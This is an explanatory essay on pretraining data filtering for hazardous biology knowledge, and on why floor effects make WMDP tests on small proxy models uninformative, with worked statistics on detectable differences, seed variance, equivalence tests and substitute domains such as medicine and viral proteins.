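# Floor effects when testing hazardous-knowledge removal on small proxy models

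## How hazardous knowledge is filtered out, and why filters are tested on small models

Pretraining data filtering removes selected documents, or selected words within documents, from a language model's training text so that the model never learns what they contain. AI developers use it mainly to keep out knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

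Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model and usually the most expensive. Software cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them step by step so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. (Some models predict a hidden token in the middle of a passage instead.) Researchers measure how well the model predicts by its loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and perfect prediction would bring the loss to zero. Researchers compute the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller set of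 examples, for instance to make the model answer questions or decline some of them.

Nobody chooses the facts that go into pretraining one at a time. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used about 410 million web documents in its experiments, which included virology along with many other subjects.

### The filtering pipeline

Filter designers divide what the model could learn into a forget domain, which is the subject knowledge to remove, and a retain domain, which is everything that should stay. The border between them is hard to draw because the text most useful to a weapon-maker is close to ordinary biology and medicine.

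O'Brien and colleagues filtered their documents in two stages. They first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the forget domain. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training set without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. It estimated the probability that each document belonged to the forget domain, and the team removed documents above a chosen threshold.

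In the final portion of the training data, which is rich in scientific text, a classifier threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5% of documents and a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%. A low threshold improves recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, but lowers precision, the share of removed documents that really were hazardous. The team chose to err on the side of removing too much. Its cruder variant skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two listed terms. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

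Filters can also remove parts of a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the knowledge to remove and used a classifier to score every token. Both versions of their method skip training the model to predict the flagged tokens. One leaves those tokens in the text as context, and the other replaces them with a placeholder. This way, a long harmless article with two medical sentences loses only those sentences. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering raised the loss on medical text as much as document filtering did, but raised it less on biology text, a subject they wanted the models to retain.

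After filtering the data, the developer trains a model from scratch on what is left and compares it with a control of the same size and training budget, trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. With all else equal, any difference in knowledge comes from the data.

Without the control, a low score on the forget domain is weak evidence that filtering worked. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (including animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how the model would have performed if those genomes had been included.

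### WMDP, the usual test

Most of this work measures hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so random guessing scores 25%, the chance level. The original paper describes 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them in biology. The public release is smaller. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives its size as 3,668 questions, and O'Brien and colleagues worked with 1,273 in biology.

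The biology part covers six areas, including virology with both peaceful and hostile uses, the history of biological weapons, and the viral vectors that carry genes into cells in gene therapy. A public exam on how to make a weapon would spread the knowledge it tests for, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and had other experts check the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive information. The benchmark therefore measures a proxy that is meant to be harmless, on the assumption that a model that doesn't know the surrounding material won't know the dangerous material either.

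There is some evidence for that assumption. While writing the benchmark, the team withdrew 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. Two models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team suppressed their knowledge of the subject. The evidence covers only two models and one method of suppression. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan.

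Some WMDP questions can be answered without knowing the subject, which matters for any score near chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and all three still chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273. Removing these left 868 questions that are harder to answer with such shortcuts. On this subset, their unfiltered control scored 43%, and the filtered model with the best balance of results scored 34%. Both scored about 45% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Filtering had roughly halved the margin above chance on the biology questions, with little visible loss of general knowledge.

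### Removing knowledge before training or suppressing it afterwards

The alternative to filtering is to train on everything and deal with the hazardous part later. A developer can fine-tune the model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the knowledge in place for anyone who finds a way around the refusal. Unlearning goes further and tries to erase the knowledge from the finished model. The method of Li and colleagues fine-tunes on two objectives at once. One pushes the model's internal activity on forget-domain text towards that of a novice, and the other holds its activity on ordinary text where it was. It brought a model with 7 billion parameters down from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, while MMLU slipped only from 58.5% to 57.0%. (The virology section of MMLU fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the cut was not clean.)

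Fine-tuning can reverse unlearning, although unlearning looks better than filtering and costs far less than training a new model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its score in that subject recovered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed for such methods is several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still scored below the unfiltered control after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That difference is the main argument for filtering when anyone can download and alter a model's parameters.

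A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous text that someone pastes into the prompt. Filters can also fail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites one that proved ineffective for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for download in 2025. The details of the filter evidently matter, so developers need a way to compare filters.

### What a comparison costs

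A classifier's accuracy on labelled examples may not predict how well it works as a filter, which is a reason to train a model on the filtered text and test it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe several classifiers they built at Anthropic to detect weapons-related text. The most accurate one on labelled examples worked by prompting a large model. But when they added a prompted classifier as a second step to their filter, the resulting model scored slightly higher on WMDP than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they had used to grade the classifiers. They discovered the failure only after training a model on the filtered text.

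Applying a filter is cheap. In the most expensive setup of O'Brien and colleagues, building the filter and running it took 0.83% of the computation of one training run. The training is what costs money, and a standard approximation shows how the cost grows:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The factor of six covers, for each parameter and token, about two operations to make a prediction and about four to work out the correction. (O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 instead of 6, mainly because they recomputed some intermediate results to save memory.) A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 DeepMind model, sets *D* at about 20 tokens per parameter. With that ratio, *C* becomes 120 × *P*², so doubling a model's size quadruples the compute needed to train it.

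Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The table gives the formula's results for four of those sizes and for the 6.9-billion-parameter size used by O'Brien and colleagues.

| Parameters | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Operations | Cost in 61-million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 million | 1.2 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | 13 |
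| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 73 |
| 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 870 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 12,800 |

One run at 1.8 billion parameters thus takes as much compute as about 870 runs at 61 million. Developers now often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, as *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) observes, but the ratio stays the same if both models get the same number of tokens per parameter. The runs in *Deep Ignorance* used about 80 tokens per parameter. Each used 128 Nvidia H100 processors for about five days, and a $476,000 computing contract covered the project's pretraining runs. In its summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the non-profit group that led the project, gives cost as one reason why so few researchers outside companies study pretraining.

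A proper comparison also takes many runs, because each classifier needs testing at several thresholds and each threshold requires training another model from scratch. A mistake may only show at the end of a long run, and fixing it means starting again. These demands make it attractive to use a proxy model, a small model that the developer trains to predict how the same choice would affect a much larger one. If the resources for one large model were enough to train 870 proxies, a developer could try nearly every filter worth considering.

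### The floor effect

Suppose a developer trains two small models, one on filtered text and the other, the control, on all the text, and both score 26% on the WMDP biology test. The control was already guessing, so there was no knowledge for the filter to take away, and the scores would be the same whether the filter was perfect or useless.

This is a floor effect, which means a result is so close to the lowest possible score that a real reduction cannot show up. Filtering can lower the score by at most the headroom, which is the distance between the control's score and chance. In the example, the headroom is one percentage point.

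Floor effects also appear in published experiments on models well above the smallest sizes. Chen and colleagues tested a model they describe only as medium-sized, and the control scored 33.7% on WMDP while the filtered model scored 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction, which is correct relative to the control's 8.7-point margin above chance. But the drop is only 2.9 points, and with a much weaker control it would be hard to tell from noise. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford models large enough to give a signal on dangerous capabilities. Even in medicine, their models below 1.8 billion parameters did too poorly on the multiple-choice exams to show whether filtering had helped.

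The usual test is therefore least informative at the model sizes where a developer can afford to compare many filters. Can small models, which have so little hazardous knowledge to remove, still show which filter would remove the most from a large model? Could AI agents that run such experiments unattended rely on the results?

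## Checking that the unfiltered model knows enough for a loss to show

Before testing any filter, a developer can train the unfiltered control and measure its headroom, which is its score on the hazardous-knowledge test minus the chance level. If the headroom is smaller than the smallest difference the test can reliably detect, the test would probably miss even a filter that removed all the hazardous knowledge, so there is little point in training a model for each filter.

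The control's training data must cover the subject. Li and colleagues drew many of the WMDP biology questions from open-access papers, so a control trained without scientific papers may score near chance for that reason alone.

### The smallest drop a test can detect

Part of any score is luck in which questions happen to be on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole supply:

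SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. A control that scores 27% on the 868 biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept after removing the easiest to guess would have 2 points of headroom over the 25% chance level, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 24% to 30%. That range includes 25%, so the control's score may be due to chance alone.

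Comparing two models adds the luck of both:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the filtered model is at 25%, this comes to 2.1 points. The smallest difference that the test detects reliably is larger still:

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE of the difference

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its statistical power). The result is about 6 points, three times the headroom. For a drop that large, the filtered model would have to score 21%, well below guessing. If the filter had removed everything, the test would detect the 2-point drop only about 16% of the time.

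The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Detecting a 2-point drop with 80% power takes roughly 7,500 questions, about twice the public release of WMDP. A developer who only cares about drops can use a one-sided test, which lowers the critical value from 1.96 to 1.64, but that still takes about 5,900 questions.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. When several questions concern the same text, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so the test contains less information than its length suggests. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Some WMDP questions may share a source paper, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the benchmark's creators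 did not publish which question came from which paper, so outsiders can't easily correct for this.

### What pairing the questions gains

The two models answer the same questions, and a question that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. Comparing them question by question therefore cancels some of the random variation, which the calculation above doesn't account for because it treats their scores as independent. The less often exactly one of the two models is right, the smaller the standard error of this comparison.

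Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the paired difference is about *p*(1 − *p*), roughly half of what two separate exams would give. By this rule of thumb, 868 questions can detect a drop of about 4.2 points, and detecting a 2-point drop takes about 3,900.

The table applies the same formulas to controls of different strength. The last column is for a filter that removes a third of the knowledge, because few filters remove all of it.

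| Control's score | Headroom | Questions needed if the filter removes everything, scored separately | The same, paired | Paired questions needed if the filter removes a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1 point | 29,800 | 15,100 | 136,000 |
| 27% | 2 points | 7,500 | 3,900 | 35,000 |
| 30% | 5 points | 1,250 | 660 | 5,900 |
| 35% | 10 points | 330 | 180 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 15 points | 150 | 80 | 750 |

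With 868 paired questions, the test can reliably detect the loss of a third of the unfiltered model's knowledge only if that model scores at least about 39%.

Pairing may help less than this when the models are close to chance. Two models that guess independently disagree, with one right and the other wrong, on 37.5% of four-option questions, and at that rate pairing gains nothing. Models that guess in the same way, for example by favouring the same answer letter, disagree less often. The developer can count the disagreements once both models exist.

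Pairing helps much more when the two models are closely related. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them. In the median comparison, exactly one of the two models was right on 12% of questions. But a filtered model and its control are trained separately, whereas a compressed model is a copy of the original, so question counts based on compressed models are probably too low for testing filters.

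### What variation between training runs costs

Two models trained on identical data can get different scores, because each run starts from different random parameters and may read the data in a different order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. If a filtered model scores 2 points below its control, the gap may come from the filter or from the seed.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in the random seed for their starting parameters. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points between models. Independent guessing on MMLU's 14,042 questions would produce a standard deviation of about 0.37 points, which a longer test would reduce. Subtracting the variances leaves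 a standard deviation of about 0.3 points from shifts that affect many answers together, and adding questions doesn't reduce it.

This remainder sets a limit on what one pair of runs can show. With *k* training runs of each model and a seed variation of *s*, the paired standard error becomes approximately:

SE of the difference = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + 2*s*² / *k*)

If *s* is 0.3 points, the smallest drop that 3,900 questions can reliably detect rises from 2 points to 2.3. With one run of each model, even an unlimited number of questions could not reliably detect a drop smaller than 1.2 points. Training each model several times would lower that limit, but it multiplies the compute needed.

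Other experiments suggest that 0.3 points is optimistic. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds in 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with the data in the same order. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the seed moved scores about twice as much as the sampling of 1,000 questions did.

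Instead of training ten controls, a developer can estimate this noise from one by saving several versions near the end of its training and measuring the spread of their scores. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmark scores that varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last saved versions of a single model. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the last 30 versions of a single model spanned 1.7 points.

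### Anthropic's 33% reduction

The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues reported comes from dividing the filtered model's margin above chance by the control's. (They drew the filtered training set from a larger pool, so that both models saw the same number of examples.) The formula is:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

A score of 1 means the filter did not change accuracy, and 0 means the filtered model is at chance. Accuracy was 33.7 ± 0.4% for the control model and 30.8 ± 0.4% for the filtered model. These are 8.7 and 5.8 points above the 25% expected by chance, so the score is 5.8 / 8.7, or 0.67.

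The strength of that result depends on the ±0.4, which Chen and colleagues do not define. It is too small to be the standard error from sampling questions in one run, which would be about 0.8 points on all 3,668 public WMDP questions. If they used only the biology and chemistry parts, which *ICCU* (2026) counts as 1,273 and 408 questions, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. The 2.9-point drop would then be 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and about 2.5 if they are compared question by question. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

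If an equally good filter is tested on a small model whose control scores 27%, losing a third of the 2-point headroom lowers the score by about 0.7 points. Detecting that loss would take about 35,000 paired questions, or 69,000 with separate scoring, and it is below the 1.2-point limit that seed variation sets for a single pair of runs. The filter would appear to do nothing, although an equally good one gave a publishable result on the medium-sized model.

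Reporting the relative score instead of the raw drop makes matters worse, because it divides by the headroom. Suppose the filtered model scores 26.3% on the 868 questions, and luck moves the control's score up or down by one standard error. If the control scores 28.5%, the filter seems to have removed 62% of the knowledge. If the control scores 25.5%, the filtered model seems to have more than two and a half times as much knowledge as the control. Below 25%, the relative score turns negative and means nothing. The relative score is useful for comparing models well above chance, but near chance the raw scores and their standard errors are safer.

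### Headroom that does not come from knowledge

A control can also score well above 25% without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biology test. A model that had learned only to do this would seem to have 21 points of headroom, but filtering out virology papers would remove none of them, so the developer would conclude that the filter had failed.

O'Brien and colleagues compiled the 868-question set to make it harder for models to answer from the options alone. Three large models shown only the options scored between 50% and 55% on the full test. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff before the benchmark's release, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

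The team made a second set of 1,076 questions in cloze format, where the model never sees the options side by side. The software attaches each answer to the question in turn, measures the probability the model assigns to it, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. The set leaves out questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

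The table shows how much of the control's apparent headroom remained on the cleaned sets. The cruder term-list filter skipped the classifier, and the mixed filter used it only in the final portion of the training data.

| Questions | Control | Headroom | Term-list filter | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 27.8 points | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 removed | 73.3% | 48.3 points | 49.1% | 56.8% |
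| The 868 kept | 43.2% | 18.2 points | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 in cloze format | 36.3% | 11.3 points | near chance | near chance |

The ranking of the two filters on the full test reverses on the 868 questions, but neither gap means much. On the 868 questions, the gap is 0.8 points, which is smaller than the standard error of 2.3 for separately scored models. On the removed questions, both filtered models still scored about twice chance or better, as one would expect if they had lost knowledge but kept the shortcuts.

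The 868 questions still allow some shortcuts, because the team removed only those that all three models had guessed correctly. The published scores imply that the three models, shown only the answer options, got 27%, 29% and 34% of the remaining questions right. The highest of these equals the mixed-filter model's score with the questions, so part of that model's remaining margin above chance may come from guessing well. A large model may also recognise a true statement among the options, so its score without the questions may not come only from shortcuts. A developer can run the same test on the control and count only the points it gains from reading the questions.

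A filter may also remove practice with exam questions along with the biology, and losing that practice would lower the score without removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning their control and the mixed-filter model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their term list flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed almost the same.

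Even a real gap between the unfiltered model's score and chance overstates how much a filter can lower the score. *SHRED* (2026) compared the answers in WMDP with the papers that researchers use as its forget domain. For cybersecurity, only 46% of correct answers shared even one long keyword with those papers. For biology, 93% did, but many of the matches were coincidental. A substantial share of the questions depends on knowledge from other sources, so filtering out exactly those papers would not lower the score to the chance level of 25%.

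### Training until the control reaches 50%

O'Brien and colleagues dealt with the floor effect by making sure their control scored well above the floor. They trained only until the control scored 50% on the public WMDP biology test and used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments. They also put more scientific text than usual into the final portion of the training data, partly to raise this score. The finished control scored 52.8%.

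The rule worked in this study, where the control had 18 points of headroom on the 868 questions. The mixed filter lowered the score by 9.3 points, about four standard errors even with separate scoring. The headroom was also large enough to measure whether fine-tuning brought the knowledge back.

As a general threshold, though, 50% on the full test is less demanding than it sounds, because always choosing the longest answer scores only 4 points lower. A target on the cleaned questions would be safer. According to the table of question counts, a score of about 39% on the 868 cleaned questions would be enough to detect a one-third reduction, before allowing for seed variation.

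The greater difficulty is the compute required. Reaching 50% took a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, the kind of run a proxy model is supposed to replace.

### When no difference appears

Finding no statistically significant difference between the two models does not show that the filter had no effect. A conventional significance test can provide evidence against the assumption of no effect but never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. A filter that removed everything from the 27% control would still give a non-significant result about 84% of the time.

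The mistake is more dangerous in the retain domain, where developers hope to find no difference. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise research projects that counted a non-significant result as a successful replication of an earlier non-significant result. A small enough sample almost guarantees such a success. Similarly, almost any filter will show "no significant drop" in general ability if the test is short.

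An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, as Lakens (2017) does in *Equivalence Tests*. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop larger than the margin and one to rule out a rise larger than the margin. If the data rule out both, the models are equivalent within that margin. This amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

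In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, for example, the control scored 45.7% on MMLU and the mixed-filter model 44.7%, a drop of 1.0 point. Wang's rule for paired questions gives a 90% interval of 0.3 to 1.7 points for the drop, so the models are equivalent within 2 points but not within 1. Whether that is good enough depends on how much general ability the developer is willing to give up. There was only one run of each model, and accounting for seed variation would widen the interval.

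Instead of setting a margin in advance, a researcher can also report the tightest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the MMLU comparison, that would be 1.7 points. Reporting the tightest margin prevents anyone from choosing a generous one after seeing the result.

Equivalence tests are still rare in this field. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had declared a margin in advance. Models with equal scores can also differ in which questions they answer correctly. This happened in 128 of the 145 comparisons, out of 1,707, where the two models had identical accuracy.

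Singh also gives tables of how many questions an equivalence test needs, but the numbers are too low. They are meant to give an 80% chance of passing when the models are truly equal. The formula accounts for random error in only one direction, so the actual chance is about 60%. For a 2-point margin on MMLU, the typical requirement should be about 3,000 questions instead of 2,164.

Developers can also test the whole procedure before relying on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how fine-tuning on harmful advice changed the behaviour of two small models. Kaplan first compared two samples from the same model, where the test should find no difference, and then models fine-tuned on known proportions of harmful advice, where it should find one. Developers testing a filter could similarly compare two controls trained with different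 seeds, and then compare a control with a model trained without a known share of the forget-domain documents. If the test cannot detect the removal of half of those documents, a null result for a new filter is very weak evidence that the filter had no effect.

An equivalence test does not fix a floor effect. If the control scores 27%, no filter can lower its true score by more than 2 points. With a margin of 3 points and enough questions, a perfect filter and a useless one would therefore both count as equivalent to no filtering. The margin has to be well below the 2-point headroom, and a margin of 1 point would require about 17,000 paired questions.

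## Choosing a substitute subject that small models can learn

When small models cannot learn the hazardous subject, a developer can test filters on a harmless subject that they do learn, such as medicine. The developer removes medical text from the training data and compares the filtered model with its control as before. The real filter will need a new classifier, because one that recognises medical text won't work on weapons-related text. But the developer hopes that what they learn about filtering methods will still apply. For example, if removing tokens works better than removing documents for medicine, it should also work better for weapons-related biology.

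### A subject the control can learn

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a practical stand-in for dangerous subjects and wanted the models to keep their knowledge of biology. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter.

The headroom in a substitute domain depends on the training text as well as the subject. The team had chosen an easier subject, but in early experiments even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on the relevant exams after training on FineWeb, a large collection of ordinary web pages. The team switched to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of the more educational pages, to give the models enough biomedical text. The smaller models were still too weak for the exams, so the team relied on loss for those.

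The exam format was another obstacle. Before testing the 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them on about 122,000 questions from general datasets, such as school science and reading comprehension. Accuracy on similar held-out questions rose from 23% to 66%. Without this fine-tuning, a control model could score near chance on a medical exam despite having learned some medicine, and the developer might then reject a usable subject.

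In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also chose medicine, for models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They chose it because it depends heavily on knowledge, models of this size learn a measurable amount of it, and biology is close enough to medicine to show collateral damage. They ranked the documents in FineWeb-Edu by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of all tokens. Their main experiment tested whether training a model to do badly at predicting some of the removed documents gives more protection than filtering alone.

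### How rare the subject should be

Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of FineWeb-Edu as medical. Hazardous subjects are much rarer. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter removed only about 5% of documents from the most scientific part of their training data, even though the team preferred removing too much to removing too little. Small models can learn medicine partly because the training data contains so much of it, but this also makes medicine a poor match for hazardous subjects.

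The amount a model learns about a subject can drop abruptly as the subject becomes rarer in the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so the team could count the facts a model had memorised. Below a certain size, models memorised almost nothing, and above it they soon memorised most of the biographies. The rarer the biographies were, the larger a model had to be to memorise them. In models with 70 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 25% of the text or less. At 20%, it was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

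Gu and colleagues explain the jump by limited capacity. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so a model stores whatever reduces that average most for the space it takes up. In simplified form, the biographies become worth storing when

*r* × *g* > (1 − *r*) × *αA* / *M*^(1 + *α*)

Here *r* is the share of biographies in the text, *M* is the model's capacity, and *g* is how much one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies. The right-hand side is the gain from using that unit on web text instead, assuming the reducible part of the web-text loss falls with capacity as *A* / *M*^*α*. That gain shrinks as models grow, so larger models can learn rarer subjects. If *α* were 0.3, a model with ten times the capacity could learn a subject about 20 times rarer.

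The 25% figure does not apply to medicine or virology. The experiment used 320,000 biographies full of random facts, all equally common, whereas real text repeats basic facts far more often than obscure ones. A small model can probably learn the basics of a rare subject and miss the details. Still, Gu and colleagues saw the same jump in loss as in accuracy, so a finer measure would not have found hidden learning below the threshold. They warn that results from small models on a small domain may predict little or nothing about larger models.

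They also found that using only a random part of the biographies, or adding more compact versions of them, helps small models. Both make each fact appear more often. A developer could do the same with a rare substitute, but the substitute would then be less like the rare subject it stands for.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested subjects at a more realistic level of rarity. The subjects were scientific papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each made up about 0.25% of the training data. About 83% of the rest was FineWeb-Edu, 15% was code in other languages and 1% was general scientific papers.

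In their main experiments, they trained models with 800 million parameters on about 40 million tokens per subject. They also trained seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters with the same proportions, so the smallest got only about 2.4 million tokens per subject. They ran each size below 2 billion parameters three times and the two largest only once.

The team's own method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small block of parameters to the model's layers for each sensitive subject. Text on a subject always updates that subject's block but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. Switching a block off after training gives a model much like one that never saw the subject. To check this, the team also trained models on data with the subject filtered out.

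Two details of the study's design limit what it shows about filtering. In the series of model sizes, filtering removed the other three subjects but kept virology, so the series does not show how the effect of removing virology changes with size. The team also labelled text by its source, so the virology filter removed only the specialist papers and left in educational web pages about virology, which counted as general text. These pages may have contained more virology than the 40 million tokens of papers, since 18% of FineWeb-Edu is medical by Rathi and Radford's definition, which includes virology.

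For models with 26 million parameters, the same team used a substitute that requires much less compute. Simple Stories is a set of about 2 million children's stories written by a language model, each labelled with one of 48 topics. The team removed the first four topics in alphabetical order, which included alien encounters and bygone eras. The clean labels and low compute make the stories useful for trying out a method. But stories about aliens share most of their vocabulary and grammar with the other stories, and a model needs little specialist knowledge to predict them.

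Viral proteins are a different kind of substitute. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions trained models to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the rest of the sequence. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. All trained on about 315 billion tokens, whereas the other teams gave larger models more data.

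The protein team defined four sets of sequences to remove, each containing the next:

| Removed from training | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

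The team used nested sets to compare broad and narrow filters within one subject. It trained one model for each combination of set and model size, except at 3 billion parameters, where it used only the two broadest sets and the unfiltered data.

### The border with what should stay

A good substitute needs another subject so closely related to it that an overly broad filter would damage knowledge of that subject first. When Chen and colleagues filtered weapons-related text, aggressive filtering mainly harmed knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, so they compared filters by their effect on questions in those subjects.

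In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, document filtering raised the loss on correct exam answers by 1.27 in medicine, 0.44 in biology and only 0.03 in general subjects. A developer who checked only the general subjects would have missed the effect on biology and concluded that the filter did almost no harm outside medicine.

The test sets for the two subjects must not overlap. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical papers from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers in other fields. Many biology papers contain some medicine, and even a perfect filter would raise the loss on those passages. To avoid mistaking this for unintended damage to biology knowledge, they had a language model remove medical documents from the non-medical sets and non-medical documents from the medical set, then removed stray tokens in a second pass.

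A model's familiarity with a format can also be mistaken for knowledge of a subject. If the only scientific papers in a training set are about virology, removing them also removes the model's exposure to citations, section headings and academic prose. Roland and colleagues therefore kept general papers in the training data and prepared them in the same way as the sensitive ones. This control doesn't replace testing a closely related subject such as immunology, because the team reported one score for all the general data, most of which is web text, and that score could hide damage to a single subject.

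The protein team also used a broad retain domain, measuring the loss on a random sample of 3,000 non-viral proteins. However, about four-fifths of the sequences in the broadest set were non-viral relatives of viral proteins. Other such relatives would probably be affected first, and a random sample may contain few of them.

The substitute should also be about as hard to separate from neighbouring subjects as the real target is, because separating two loosely related subjects is an easier test for a filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, such as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues say that a clean separation may be impossible with any method if the overlap is large enough.

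### From medicine to weapons knowledge

Models learn both medicine and weapons-related biology from text, so it is reasonable to expect similar filters to work on both. In larger models, O'Brien and colleagues filtered weapons-related biology directly and lowered scores on it with little visible loss elsewhere, as Rathi and Radford did in medicine. These results support filtering in general, but a developer choosing between two filters needs to know whether the one that works better on medicine also works better on weapons-related biology.

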